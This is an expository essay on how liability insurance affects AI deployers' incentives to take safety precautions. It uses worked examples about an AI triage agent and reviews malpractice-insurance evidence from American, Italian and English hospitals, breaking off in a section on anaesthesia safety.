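# Liability insurance and the incentive of AI deployers to invest in safety

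## How liability insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to take care

Liability insurance pays a policyholder's damages and legal costs when the law holds them responsible for harm to others, whereas fire and health insurance pay for the policyholder's own losses. American employers began to buy liability insurance in the 1880s to cover claims by injured workers, and the courts then had to decide whether people should be allowed to insure against their own negligence. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) traces the history of this doubt. The courts allowed the insurance, but the doubt was reasonable, because policyholders have less reason to prevent losses that an insurer will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. The idea that insurers can encourage care by charging careless customers more is nearly as old. Companies that deploy AI systems now face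 the same question, since people harmed by those systems can sue and the companies can insure against the suits.

### Who buys cover, and what an AI deployer controls

Most of what follows about buyers comes from Abraham and Sharkey's *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* (2024). The main policy for American businesses is commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury and property damage. Small firms tend to add a second policy that pays once a loss exceeds the first policy's limit, the most that insurer will pay. Large firms use brokers to stack several layers of coverage, and they usually pay routine claims themselves, either through a deductible (the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays) or through a captive (an insurance company that the firm owns). A standard policy gives the insurer the right and the duty to defend suits against the policyholder, and the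 power to settle them, so small and medium-sized defendants end up as "something close to figureheads".

Abraham and Sharkey estimate that liability insurance pays 80–85% of the cost of American tort claims (claims for damages by injured people), including legal defence. This figure is probably somewhat high. They assume that businesses bear 40% of their own tort costs, but they calculate this as 40% of the $119 billion that insurers pay on behalf of businesses, rather than 40% of businesses' total tort costs. Correcting this lowers the insured share to about three quarters. Either way, insurers pay most of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit affects most firms through their insurers.

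An AI deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own business or service, and an AI developer is the organisation that builds and trains the model. These are often different companies, and they can prevent different things. The deployer decides which tasks the system gets, what it is allowed to do (for example, whether it can send a refund or only draft one), and when a person checks its work. If the model misreads a certain kind of message, only the developer can train it not to, but the deployer can work around the weakness, narrow the use or switch to another supplier. A higher premium can push the deployer to take any of these steps, but it doesn't enable the deployer to fix the model.

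### A worked example

Suppose a property-management company lets an AI agent sort tenants' repair requests by urgency. Each year there is a 4% chance that the agent marks a gas leak as routine and the resulting explosion costs the company $2 million in damages and legal fees. For $30,000 a year, the company could pay someone to read the requests marked routine, which would cut the chance to 2%. The expected loss would fall from $80,000 a year to $40,000, so the reviewer would save $40,000 and cost $30,000. Counting everyone's losses, the company should hire the reviewer. Whether it does depends on how much of the $40,000 saving it keeps.

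| The company's position | What the reviewer saves the company each year | Does it pay $30,000 for the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent, no insurance | $40,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Full cover, premium passes on 80% of the saving | $32,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, premium passes on 50% of the saving | $20,000 | No |
| No insurance, assets of $1 million | $20,000 | No |
| Assets of $1 million, must carry full cover at a risk-based price | $40,000 | Yes |

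The numbers are invented and exclude the insurer's expenses and the damage an explosion would do to the company's reputation, but they are enough to show where the two views of insurance differ.

A solvent company without insurance bears the whole loss, so it keeps the whole $40,000 saving if it hires the reviewer for $30,000, and it comes out $10,000 ahead. Full cover at a flat premium, the same price for every company in that line of business, removes this incentive because the company still pays for the reviewer but the saving goes to the insurer. A sensible finance director would then cut the post. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that liability cover is more prone to this problem than insurance of one's own losses, because people who insure against their own injuries still have to live with the injuries.

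If all the companies reason this way and go without a reviewer, the insurer expects to pay out $80,000 a year on each and has to charge at least that. A reviewer and a $40,000 premium would together have cost $70,000, so every company is at least $10,000 worse off. No company can fix this alone, because hiring its own reviewer would not change the group's premium. If half the companies have reviewers, the flat premium is $60,000, and a careful company pays $20,000 more than its own risk warrants, on top of the reviewer's wages. Careful companies then drop either the reviewer or the insurance. Baker and Siegelman (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and Insurance Law*, describe the general pattern, which economists call adverse selection, in which the people who buy insurance tend to be riskier than average because insurers cannot tell customers apart.

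Risk-based pricing is the obvious way to restore the incentive to take care. The insurer sets each premium by the policyholder's own expected losses, judging from its safeguards, its record or both. In practice the insurer sees the safeguards imperfectly and passes on only part of what they save. Suppose a reviewer costs $30,000 and reduces expected losses by $40,000. The company will hire the reviewer if the insurer passes on 80% of that reduction ($32,000), but not if it passes on 50% ($20,000). The break-even share is 75%, but it would be only 25% for a $10,000 safeguard with the same effect. A modest discount may therefore be enough to get companies to adopt cheap safeguards but not expensive ones, including some that are well worth having.

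### The insurer's other tools

A deductible leaves the policyholder with what Baker and Siegelman call "skin in the game", but it gives little incentive to prevent rare, large losses. The reviewer lowers the chance of a loss by two percentage points, so with a $100,000 deductible, hiring one saves the company an expected $2,000 a year. Without help from pricing, the deductible would have to be $1.5 million to justify the reviewer's annual cost of $30,000, and a deductible that large would leave the company with little insurance. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout finds this misleading, arguing that even small deductibles can change behaviour out of proportion to their size, and cites an experiment in health insurance. Patients may well behave like that, but it is less clear that a company would when comparing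 a $2,000 saving with a $30,000 cost.

The insurer can also inspect a customer's operations. Ben-Shahar and Logue, the best-known advocates of insurance as a form of safety regulation, report in an article for the Cato Institute that pollution insurers send engineers to advise customers and examine how they build landfills and dispose of waste. After an inspection, the insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover or reject the applicant. Underwriting is the process of deciding whether to cover an applicant, on what conditions and at what price. After a loss, the insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application.

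Competition should favour insurers that use these powers well, which is a main argument of *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012). Suppose two insurers bid for the property manager's business. One doesn't require the reviewer and charges $80,000. The other requires the reviewer, who costs $30,000, and charges $40,000, so the company pays $70,000 in total. The strict insurer wins the customer, but it can spend at most the $10,000 difference on checking whether the reviewer exists and actually reads the requests. If checking costs $12,000 a year, the lax insurer wins. This fits Trout's finding that insurers put much more effort into reducing the losses of large commercial clients than those of small businesses and consumers.

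A condition of cover requires every insured company to take a precaution, whatever it costs them, while a risk-based premium lets each company choose between taking the precaution and paying more for insurance. Suppose a reviewer would prevent $40,000 of expected harm but cost a particular company $50,000. That company does better to go without the reviewer and pay the higher premium, and society as a whole is better off too, because the reviewer would cost more than the harm prevented. Ben-Shahar and Logue liken a risk-based premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity causes to others.

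Finally, insurers can try to lower the risk for all their customers at once, by paying for safety research or lobbying for stricter rules. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. No single driver would pay for either, but an insurer will as long as its competitors don't get most of the benefit.

### Why past claims say little about rare losses

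Pricing by safeguards requires the insurer to know which safeguards work. Experience rating, which adjusts the premium to the policyholder's own past claims, seems to avoid the need: count the claims, and charge accordingly. The trouble is luck. A careful company can have an explosion in its first year, and a careless one can go for decades without. Actuaries therefore blend the company's history with that of similar companies:

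premium = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average

"Own record" here means the company's average yearly losses in the past, and "group average" means the same figure for the group. Z, the credibility of the record, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the company pays the flat group price, and at 1 it pays for its own history alone. (The insurer adds its expenses on top.)

When claims are rare, Z has to be small, because the claims record contains little information. In the example, a company without a reviewer has a 66% chance of going ten years without a claim, and a company with a reviewer has an 82% chance. Since both are likely to have no claims in that time, a record without claims barely helps an insurer tell them apart.

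A standard rule sets the weight given to a company's own record at Z = n / (n + K), where n is the number of years on record and K is the random variation in one company's yearly losses divided by the genuine variation between companies. If half the companies in the group have reviewers, K is 290, so ten years of history give Z = 10/300, or about 0.03. Hiring the reviewer lowers the company's recorded losses by $40,000 a year in the long run, but lowers its premium by only Z times that, or roughly $1,300. Z would have to reach 0.75 to make the reviewer worth hiring, which would take 870 years of records.

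By contrast, an operator with a thousand sites, each running this same risk independently, gathers a thousand site-years of history every year, and its Z passes 0.77 after the first. Experience rating can thus give a strong incentive to a big organisation with frequent claims and almost none to a small firm whose danger is a single disaster. It has other weaknesses too. Where claims surface many years after the careless act, as they did with asbestos, the premium rises too late to influence the firm's care, and the firm may no longer exist. Even when the premium rises promptly, the firm doesn't learn from the increase what to change. Abraham and Sharkey remark that experience rating "may create strong incentives in theory" while sending only blunt signals, in which case firms have a reason to take more care but don't know how.

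For rare losses, then, insurers have to base the price on the safeguards. To do that they need to know how well the safeguards work, which no single policyholder can find out alone. An insurer with a thousand customers of each kind would expect about 40 claims a year from those without reviewers and 20 from those with them, and would soon notice the difference. The property manager alone would probably have no claims in ten years, with or without a reviewer.

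### Firms that could not pay

The example so far assumed a company with at least $2 million to lose. Suppose it has only $1 million. A $2 million judgment would take all of it and leave the victims with half of what they are owed. The company's expected loss is $40,000 a year without the reviewer and $20,000 with one. The reviewer would save it $20,000, which is less than the reviewer costs, so the company declines. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Part of the threat of liability has no effect on such a firm. In this example, any uninsured firm with less than $1.5 million would decline the reviewer. Judgment-proof firms are usually small businesses, though Trout notes that a catastrophe can put a large firm in the same position.

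Such a firm has no good reason to buy full cover voluntarily. Going without both insurance and the reviewer costs it an expected $40,000 a year. A risk-priced policy plus the reviewer costs $70,000, and the extra $30,000 mostly protects other people. This is the standard case for compulsory insurance. If the firm must carry full cover at a risk-based price, it pays through its premium for damages it could not have covered itself. The premium is $80,000 without the reviewer and $40,000 with one, so the firm hires the reviewer, who costs only $30,000.

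The bill may also lead the firm to stop using the agent, if the agent is worth less to it than $70,000 a year. Economists distinguish between a firm's care level and its activity level. The care level is how much precaution the firm takes each time it does something risky, and the activity level is how much of the risky thing it does. Compulsory cover affects both. Insurers generally find activity easier to observe than care, because counting the requests an agent handles is simpler than judging how attentively someone reviews them.

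However, compulsory insurance can do harm if premiums don't reflect risk. If the law requires the same firm to buy cover at a flat premium, the firm's benefit from any safeguard drops from half the expected saving to nothing. The firm would have paid $15,000 for a safeguard as good as the reviewer before the law changed, but not afterwards.

Trout takes one qualification to this theory from the economist Randolph Beard. A firm that would go bankrupt after an accident pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise have received, so precautions effectively cost it less. In the example, the saving is only $600, because the firm would have lost the $30,000 it spends on the reviewer anyway in the 2% of years with an explosion. The saving shrinks as accidents become rarer.

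### Do insurers regulate, or only repair?

Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that insurers can regulate safety, sometimes better than the government can. Insurers have more information about risk, they lose money when they misjudge it, and competition pushes them to find cheap ways of preventing losses. In their view, a vague threat of liability does little until an insurer turns it into a list of measures with prices attached. Catherine Sharkey, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2012, admired it but noted that some of its claims "still await empirical testing", and she expected the insurer's role to vary considerably between lines of insurance.

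Abraham and Schwarcz named this view the "regulation thesis" and reject most of it. They hold that insurers' safety measures mainly limit damage that insurance itself creates. In the example, a solvent company would have hired the reviewer if it had no insurance. A premium that passes on 80% of the saving persuades the insured company to hire the reviewer too, but this only restores an incentive that the policy took away, and the tenants are no safer than they would have been without insurance. At 50%, the company would not hire the reviewer. Getting a company to take more care than it would have taken uninsured is much harder.

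Insurers can also profit without improving safety. A better legal defence reduces payouts, as fewer accidents do, so an insurer may prefer lawyers where they are cheaper than precautions. Trout regards this as the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, and thinks clearer and stricter liability rules would leave less room for it. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) go further and warn that insurers may use tactics that keep risks high or even raise them, giving kidnapping insurance as one example. Insurers have a motive to do this because higher risks bring higher premiums: an insurer that earns a tenth of each premium makes $8,000 a year from a company without a reviewer and only $4,000 from a company with one. But once the year's premium is fixed, the insurer gains from every accident avoided. It therefore has a fairly strong interest in this year's safety,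 while its interest in a permanently safer market depends on how many more customers lower prices would attract.

Both camps agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often, how much and under what conditions. Trout, who works at a company that sells insurance for AI agents, offers a model for sorting the cases. It starts from an ideal firm that is solvent, well informed and fully exposed to liability, and that takes the right amount of care. Real firms fall short of this ideal even without insurance, because they could not pay the damages, expect the government to rescue them, are racing a competitor or are too optimistic about their luck. Insurance then reduces care through moral hazard and increases it through the insurer's efforts to reduce risk. Harm is lower than it would be without insurance only if the increase in care is larger than the reduction.

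Insurance can therefore improve a firm's care only where the earlier distortions have led it to take the wrong amount. Suppose the property manager is solvent but overconfident, and believes that the yearly chance of an explosion is 1% without a reviewer and 0.5% with one. Uninsured, it declines the reviewer because it expects to save only $10,000, which is less than the reviewer costs. An insurer's quote of $80,000 without a reviewer and $40,000 with one corrects the mistake, because the reviewer now saves the firm $40,000 in premiums, whatever its managers believe about their agent. Trout expects insurance to improve care less where the victims are the firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and more where they are strangers and the accidents are rare and very large. Trout therefore proposes compulsory cover for the developers of the most advanced models.

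Trout's model is qualitative and doesn't estimate the strength of each force, but it does make sense of the disagreement. Abraham and Schwarcz's argument looks strongest for solvent firms that understand their risks, and Ben-Shahar and Logue's for firms with too little money to be deterred by liability or too little knowledge to act on the threat. How many AI deployers are in each position is an empirical question.

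### What studies actually compare

Much of the evidence from older lines of insurance compares the effects of more and less liability. For example, researchers check whether accidents rise after a state caps the damages that victims can claim. If accidents rise and the defendants were insured throughout, insurance had not removed all of the incentive to take care. If accidents don't rise, insurance may have weakened the incentive, or the threat of liability may never have affected the defendants' behavior. Neither result shows what the same defendants would have done without insurance.

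Other studies compare risk-priced insurance with flat-priced insurance. They show whether firms respond to premiums, which matters a great deal in designing a policy, but their baseline is a firm that has already lost its incentive to take care because its premium is flat. In the example, moving from a flat premium to one that passes on 80% of the saving halves the number of explosions. For a solvent company, this only restores the level of safety it would have had without insurance.

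To test directly whether liability insurance makes firms more or less careful, researchers have to compare how firms behave with and without it under the same liability rules. Such comparisons are scarce, partly because nearly everyone in many lines of business has cover, and partly because those who choose to buy it differ from those who don't. For example, people who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more, so a researcher could mistake their existing caution for an effect of the insurance. A law that makes cover compulsory avoids this problem because firms have to buy it however cautious they are. But it shows only how insurance affects firms that were previously uninsured, and a disproportionate number of those could not have paid damages themselves.

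## Medical malpractice: insured doctors and hospitals rated on their claims

Malpractice insurance is a hard test of whether liability can still encourage care once an insurer pays the damages. Almost all American doctors carry it, and their premiums depend little on their own records, so they are much like the property manager with full cover at a flat price. If such cover removed the whole incentive, a law that made lawsuits less costly for doctors would leave their patients no worse off. Economists have tested this many times, mostly by following states that limited what patients can win in court.

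### What happened when states capped damages

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering rather than for bills and lost wages. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared hospitals in these five states with hospitals in 26 states that introduced no cap. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in the states without new caps from the change in the capped states. This removes the effect of anything that affected hospitals everywhere, such as a new surgical technique. They measured safety with 22 indicators, drawn from hospital billing records, of mishaps that good care usually prevents.

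Preventable injuries rose in the states that capped malpractice damages. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early version of Zabinski and Black's paper for Jotwell in 2015, reports an increase of 10–15%. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that the 2020 version put the increase at 16% and estimated that malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. In the published article, Zabinski and Black conclude that certain non-fatal mishaps became more common. Taken at face value, the 2020 figures imply a large response from people whose insurers pay the claims.

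The estimate should be treated with caution because it covers only five states and relies on billing records, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that some other change in those states could have caused the decline in safety. Deaths did not rise, they say, because the extra mistakes were usually not serious enough to kill. They found that safety declined gradually, so a study of only the first year or two after a cap could easily miss the decline.

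Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, covered a longer period, with hospital data from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. They looked at deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, hospital stays that good outpatient care would have avoided, cancer screening, and injuries to mothers during childbirth. For every measure, the estimated effect of liability was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were also fairly precise, which is evidence against a large effect. At one end of the 95% confidence interval, going without a cap lowered hospital death rates by only 2%.

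The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Neither finds that caps cause many deaths, and the increase Zabinski and Black found is in non-fatal hospital mishaps, most of which Frakes and Jena did not measure.

Frakes and Jena attribute the weak effect to the standard that courts apply. Courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors customarily do, so the profession sets its own standard, and the threat of higher damages gives doctors little reason to exceed it. They tested this explanation in states that switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national practice. The quality of care rose substantially where the new rule demanded more than local doctors had been providing, and it didn't fall where the rule demanded less. This supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's view that a vague threat of liability does little until someone turns it into particular precautions,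 although here a court did that rather than an insurer.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 37 studies, is the broadest survey of this research. The review shares an author with the paper by Frakes and Jena. The table gives its study counts, and some studies appear in more than one row because they measured several outcomes.

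| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient-safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Needleman objects that they count statistically significant results, and that many of the studies were too small to produce one. On Needleman's reading, the estimates in all but one of the studies of legal reform were consistent with less liability being associated with poorer care. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because an imprecise estimate is consistent with many possible effects. But Needleman is right that the failure of many small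 studies to detect an effect doesn't show that the effect is zero. The studies also differed too much for their data to be pooled.

The most recent review is Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, which the Kentucky Hospital Association funded. Courtemanche and Garuccio cover more than 100 pieces of evidence and conclude that caps on noneconomic damages mostly don't harm patients. They list the Zabinski and Black result as an exception, with no change in deaths but more non-fatal incidents. They also conclude that caps tend to reduce the quantity of care outside obstetrics and diagnostic testing, and infer that some of that care was defensive medicine, meaning treatment that protects the doctor from a lawsuit without helping the patient. So even when insured doctors respond to liability, they can respond with wasteful care.

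On this evidence, liability probably prevents some non-fatal injuries in hospitals even though the defendants are insured, but it probably has little effect on deaths. But these studies all measure the effect of differences in liability, not in insurance, so they cannot show whether the same doctors would have been more careful if they were uninsured.

Doctors on American military bases are immune from malpractice suits when they treat active-duty patients, and the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied how this immunity affects care. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio's summary, immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and spending on hospital care, and had no detectable effect on a range of birth outcomes. If removing liability entirely did not harm these mothers and babies, then insurance, which only weakens liability, is unlikely to have made them much less safe. But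 military doctors work under military discipline, so the result may not carry over to private clinics.

One reform, limiting joint and several liability, does seem to improve care. Under this rule, a patient injured by several defendants can collect the whole award from any one of them. Many states have limited the rule, often according to each defendant's share of the fault. Among the obstetric results that Courtemanche and Garuccio collected on these limits, six show better outcomes, three show no change and none shows worse outcomes. A likely reason is that a doctor can no longer count on a richer co-defendant, such as the hospital, to pay the doctor's share. An AI deployer that expects to be sued alongside the much larger company that built its model is similarly tempted to count on that company to pay.

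### Why so little of the cost reaches the doctor

Most negligence never leads to damages. Engstrom reports that only around 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims receives no payment. About 17 of every 1,000 negligent injuries therefore lead to a payment. Rolph (1991), in *Merit Rating for Physicians' Malpractice Premiums*, studied an insurer that covered about 70% of New Jersey's doctors and found an average payment of $85,000 in 1987 dollars. Together, these figures imply average damages of roughly $1,400 per negligent injury. This crude calculation leaves out legal fees, but it suggests that the financial threat would be small even for a doctor with no insurance.

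Insurance then removes most of what is left. The Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* says the cost of any negligent act is "diffused over all premium payers". Engstrom writes that cover is compulsory in most states. The count depends on the definition of compulsory, because some states require cover only from doctors who want to join a state fund that pays the top part of large awards. Nearly all doctors are insured either way, so the exact number matters little for their incentives, and researchers have no sizeable group of uninsured doctors to use as a comparison.

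A doctor's premium depends mainly on specialty and location. The New Jersey insurer classified doctors by specialty and by how much surgery they did, and in 1988 it charged pathologists $4,000 a year, obstetricians $31,000 and neurosurgeons $42,000. These prices may affect doctors' activity level, for instance by discouraging a family doctor from taking up surgery, but they don't reward a neurosurgeon for being careful.

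Even for doctors as a group, premiums follow claims only loosely. *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?* (Black, Traczynski and Udalova, 2022) uses American data from 1990 to 2017 and estimates that when insurers' spending on payouts and legal defence changes by 10%, premiums change by only about 4%, even after several years. One would expect a change near 10%. A later version of the work, *Some Puzzles in Medical Malpractice Insurance Pricing* (Black, Rossi and colleagues), finds that damage caps cut insurers' costs, but at most part of the savings reached premiums, and insurers became much more profitable.

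This makes the Zabinski and Black result more puzzling. If caps lowered premiums only a little, and doctors' premiums didn't depend on their own conduct, then cheaper insurance can't be why hospitals became less safe.

A malpractice suit also takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms the doctor's reputation, and insurance doesn't cover these losses. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31% of doctors have been sued and that more than 70% of those suits end without a payment, so many doctors suffer these losses even when they win. Caps on damages seem to reduce the number of claims as well as their size, and so spare doctors some of the uninsured losses. A large deployer may face similar losses when newspapers report a suit over its AI agent. A small, little-known deployer has less to fear from publicity.

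Caps can also affect safety through hospitals. Sage and Underhill's editorial *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), which accompanied the review by Mello and colleagues, calls the individual doctor who buys a policy "a fading model". Hospitals and other large organisations increasingly carry the risk themselves, through captives or their own funds. A cap then reduces what the hospital itself pays for claims, so it has less reason to spend on safety. Commercial insurers also have less reason to press their customers to be careful when claims cost less. We can't tell from the rise in injuries after caps which of these pressures weakened.

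### Rating one doctor at a time

The obvious remedy for flat premiums is to base each doctor's premium on their own claims. In *Experience Rating in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (1978), Phelps offered some conjectures about why doctors were choosing cover that didn't do this. Ellis, Gallup and McGuire provided some support for experience rating in *Should Medical Professional Liability Insurance Be Experience Rated?* (1990). They studied all paid claims that closed over four years in New York and found that doctors within the same specialty differ significantly in their risk.

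Even so, it is very hard to tell individual doctors apart by their claims. In Rolph's data, the average doctor had a paid claim about once in twenty years, and a general practitioner who did no surgery about once in fifty, which is longer than a career. If claims fell on the doctors in a class at random, the variance of their claim counts would equal the mean. Over about seven years, the ratio of variance to mean was 1.1 for obstetricians, which could easily be chance, and 1.3 for orthopaedic surgeons. With these ratios, the credibility formula gives an obstetrician's own seven-year record a weight of only about 9%, and an orthopaedic surgeon's about 23%.

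The size of past payments doesn't help either. Rolph found that individual doctors don't differ systematically in how much their claims cost, since the amount depends on how badly the patient was hurt, and a few very large awards account for much of the total. The same surgical mistake may cost the insurer far more if the patient is a young parent.

An insurer that tries to rate doctors anyway has to decide when to raise the premium. Raising it as soon as a patient files a claim punishes many doctors who will turn out to owe nothing, but if the insurer waits until the claim closes, years may pass between the mistake and the surcharge. The insurer also has to adjust for the number of patients a doctor sees and how sick they are, since doctors with more or sicker patients tend to face more claims at the same standard of care. Otherwise, the surcharge would encourage doctors to turn difficult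 patients away.

Ellis, Gallup and McGuire calculated premiums under full experience rating and found that it would impose large penalties, and that doctors with identical true risks would pay different amounts because some had been unlucky. *Equity and accuracy in medical malpractice insurance pricing* (1990) similarly found that a scheme based on each doctor's own losses would substantially penalise a bad record. Large penalties create the incentive to avoid claims, so they aren't a fault in themselves. But doctors buy insurance largely to protect themselves from bad luck, and a premium that follows their claims closely returns much of that risk to them.

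Insurers have used premium surcharges sparingly. In a 1986 survey by Rolph and colleagues, 28 of the 31 doctor-owned insurers that replied said they used them, but Rolph cites work by the economist Frank Sloan showing that most such programmes affected fewer than 1% of doctors and at most doubled their premiums. Most insurers chose a surcharge that seemed a suitable "slap on the wrist" instead of calculating it from claims data. Only four of the 31 used deductibles. Industry sources told Rolph that deductibles could create conflict between the doctor and the insurer when they defend a claim together, because they would have different financial stakes.

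The same insurers had stronger tools. Most (87%) sometimes restricted what a doctor could do, for example by limiting which procedures the policy covered, while 42% had required further training and 36% had required supervision. These measures also reached fewer than 1% of policyholders. They may well have protected the patients of a few dangerous doctors, but they gave the other 99% little reason to change. In the paper's subtitle, Rolph calls rating individual doctors "only a modest deterrent", and surcharges on so few people did little to test anything stronger.

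Like a single doctor, a small AI deployer rarely faces claims. For medicine, Sloan suggested rating the hospital, which treats enough patients for its record to be informative and where colleagues can review each other's work. *Equity and accuracy* similarly proposes basing premiums on the record of a group, such as a hospital's medical staff.

### Piedmont's hospitals begin to pay for their own claims

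In 2005, the Italian region of Piedmont began basing what public hospitals pay for liability cover partly on their claims. These hospitals deliver more than 95% of the region's babies and must provide liability cover for their medical staff. Before 2005, each hospital's premium was a percentage of its payroll, so hospitals with the same payroll paid the same premium whatever their claims record. The region then set up a common fund of €15 million a year, which it raised to €20 million in 2008. Hospitals still contributed 30% of the fund according to payroll, but the other 70% depended on the compensation awarded against each hospital over the previous three years.

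This makes an additional claim expensive for a hospital. Suppose that awards across the region total €15 million a year, the same as the fund, and that hospitals pay the claims-based 70% of the fund, or €10.5 million a year, in proportion to their awards over three years. A hospital that loses an additional €300,000 case adds 0.67% to the region's three-year total of €45 million, so it pays about €70,000 more each year for three years. It therefore bears about €210,000 of the €300,000, where previously it would have borne almost nothing.

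Amaral-Garcia, Bertoli and Grembi (2014), in *Does Experience Rating Improve Obstetric Practices?*, studied how the new scheme affected births, using records of 265,537 deliveries at 33 hospitals between 2002 and 2009. The scheme began throughout the region at once, so no hospitals there remained under the old one for comparison.

Amaral-Garcia and colleagues got around this by using a difference between local courts. The hospitals lie in 16 court districts. In ten of them, judges set noneconomic damages from a schedule, a table that gives an amount for each combination of injury and age. In the other six, judges used no schedule, so awards were less predictable. Once a hospital's contribution depended on the awards against it, hospitals in these six districts faced more financial risk. The researchers therefore expected them to respond more strongly to the new scheme, and compared the change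 in their births with the change at hospitals in the other ten districts. The district boundaries date from 1861 and were drawn for reasons unrelated to malpractice insurance.

They chose caesarean sections as their main outcome, though stronger liability could either raise or lower the number performed. Hospitals may perform more of them to avoid claims, because surgery protects the baby from some of the most expensive injuries. *First Do No Harm?* (2006), a study of American births by the economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod, presents a model in which the direction depends on how widely doctors already use the procedure. If they operate on many patients who don't need it, an error is more likely with the operation than without it, and stronger liability should lead to fewer operations. There was good reason to expect this in Italy, where the caesarean rate rose from 11% of births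 in 1980 to 38% in 2009, with no apparent gain in safety for mothers or babies.

Across all 33 hospitals, the caesarean rate fell by at least 2.3 percentage points, or 7%, in the districts without schedules relative to those with them. When the comparison was limited to hospitals in the districts without schedules and their nearest neighbours across the boundary, the relative fall was at least 3.7 points, or 11.6%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2005, and the gap appeared from the year after the reform. Excluding weekend births, when caesareans are more often emergencies, made little difference.

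Amaral-Garcia and colleagues then tested whether hospitals were simply steering risky mothers elsewhere. They estimated each mother's chance of needing a caesarean from factors such as her age, earlier caesareans and whether she was carrying twins. This predicted risk didn't change after the reform, but the part of the caesarean rate that the mothers' characteristics couldn't explain fell, which suggests that doctors were cutting back on caesareans done for convenience or out of habit.

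However, mothers' complications, which occurred in about 15–17% of deliveries, did not change significantly. Hospitals near the boundaries showed some sign of fewer preventable injuries in vaginal births, but the evidence was statistically weak. Any decline may also reflect the mix of mothers rather than better care, because when low-risk mothers stop having caesareans, the average vaginal birth becomes less risky even if doctors are no more careful. Fewer unnecessary operations with no increase in complications is still an improvement, since it spares women surgery and saves money. But the caesarean rate measures what doctors do, not the harm that liability is supposed to reduce.

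The same drop might have been a bad sign in another country. The American studies of legal reform that Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed contain ten findings that reform reduced caesareans and other intensive obstetric procedures, ten that it increased them and thirty of no effect. So a change in the caesarean rate is a poor guide to safety unless one knows whether doctors operate too much or too little.

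Only six hospitals near the boundaries were on the affected side, so a change of management at one or two of them could also have affected the result. The comparison measures only the extra response in districts with unpredictable awards. If every hospital in Piedmont became more careful by the same amount, the comparison would miss it, and the total effect could be larger than the estimate. The baseline was a flat premium, so the study doesn't show that hospitals became more careful than they would have been with no insurance.

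The doctors were civil servants, each working at one hospital, and the hospital paid the contribution. For the reform to reduce caesareans, managers had to care about the contribution and then change practice on the maternity ward, perhaps by questioning operations that had no clear medical reason. An employer with some control over its staff is probably better placed to do this. An AI deployer is in a similar position, since it pays the premium and controls how its business uses the agent.

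### English hospitals and discounts for safeguards

Hospitals in England pay into a common liability fund too, and they could earn a discount on their contributions by meeting standards for risk management. This avoids some of the problems with claims records, because a hospital gets the discount when it adopts the safeguard, without waiting years to see whether fewer patients sue.

The economist Paul Fenn and colleagues studied whether the discounts made patients safer, using rates from 2001 to 2008 of MRSA, a bacterial infection that resists common antibiotics and spreads easily in hospitals. According to Amaral-Garcia and colleagues' summary, hospitals that could pay less managed to lower their infection rates. This is more direct evidence on patient safety than the Piedmont result, because an infection is itself a harm to the patient. Infections are also frequent enough to measure at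 a single hospital, unlike most injuries that lead to large awards.

The discount may not be the only cause of the improvement. The government was pressing hospitals to reduce MRSA in the same years, and a well-run hospital is likely to have both good paperwork and clean wards. The incentive also depends on the standards. If an inspector can verify that a hospital has a written hand-washing policy but not that nurses follow it, the hospital may work on the policy rather than on hand-washing itself.

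An earlier study by Fenn and colleagues shows how hospitals can respond when they pay more for claims but choose for themselves how to reduce them. English hospitals had different deductibles, so some stood to pay more than others when a patient sued. Those that stood to pay more used expensive scans more often. Some of those scans presumably caught illnesses that doctors would otherwise have missed, and others were probably defensive medicine. A discount for a particular safeguard leaves less room for such waste, provided that whoever writes the standard chooses a safeguard that works.

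### How anaesthesia became safer

Insurers and patient-safety advocates cite anaesthesia as a success more often than any other specialty. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. In many of the worst claims against them, the patient had stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed until it had caused brain damage or death.

New instruments made this much easier to notice. The pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger, continuously measures the oxygen in the patient's blood. The capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe or has gone into the gullet by mistake. Both became practical for everyday use in operating rooms during the 1980s.

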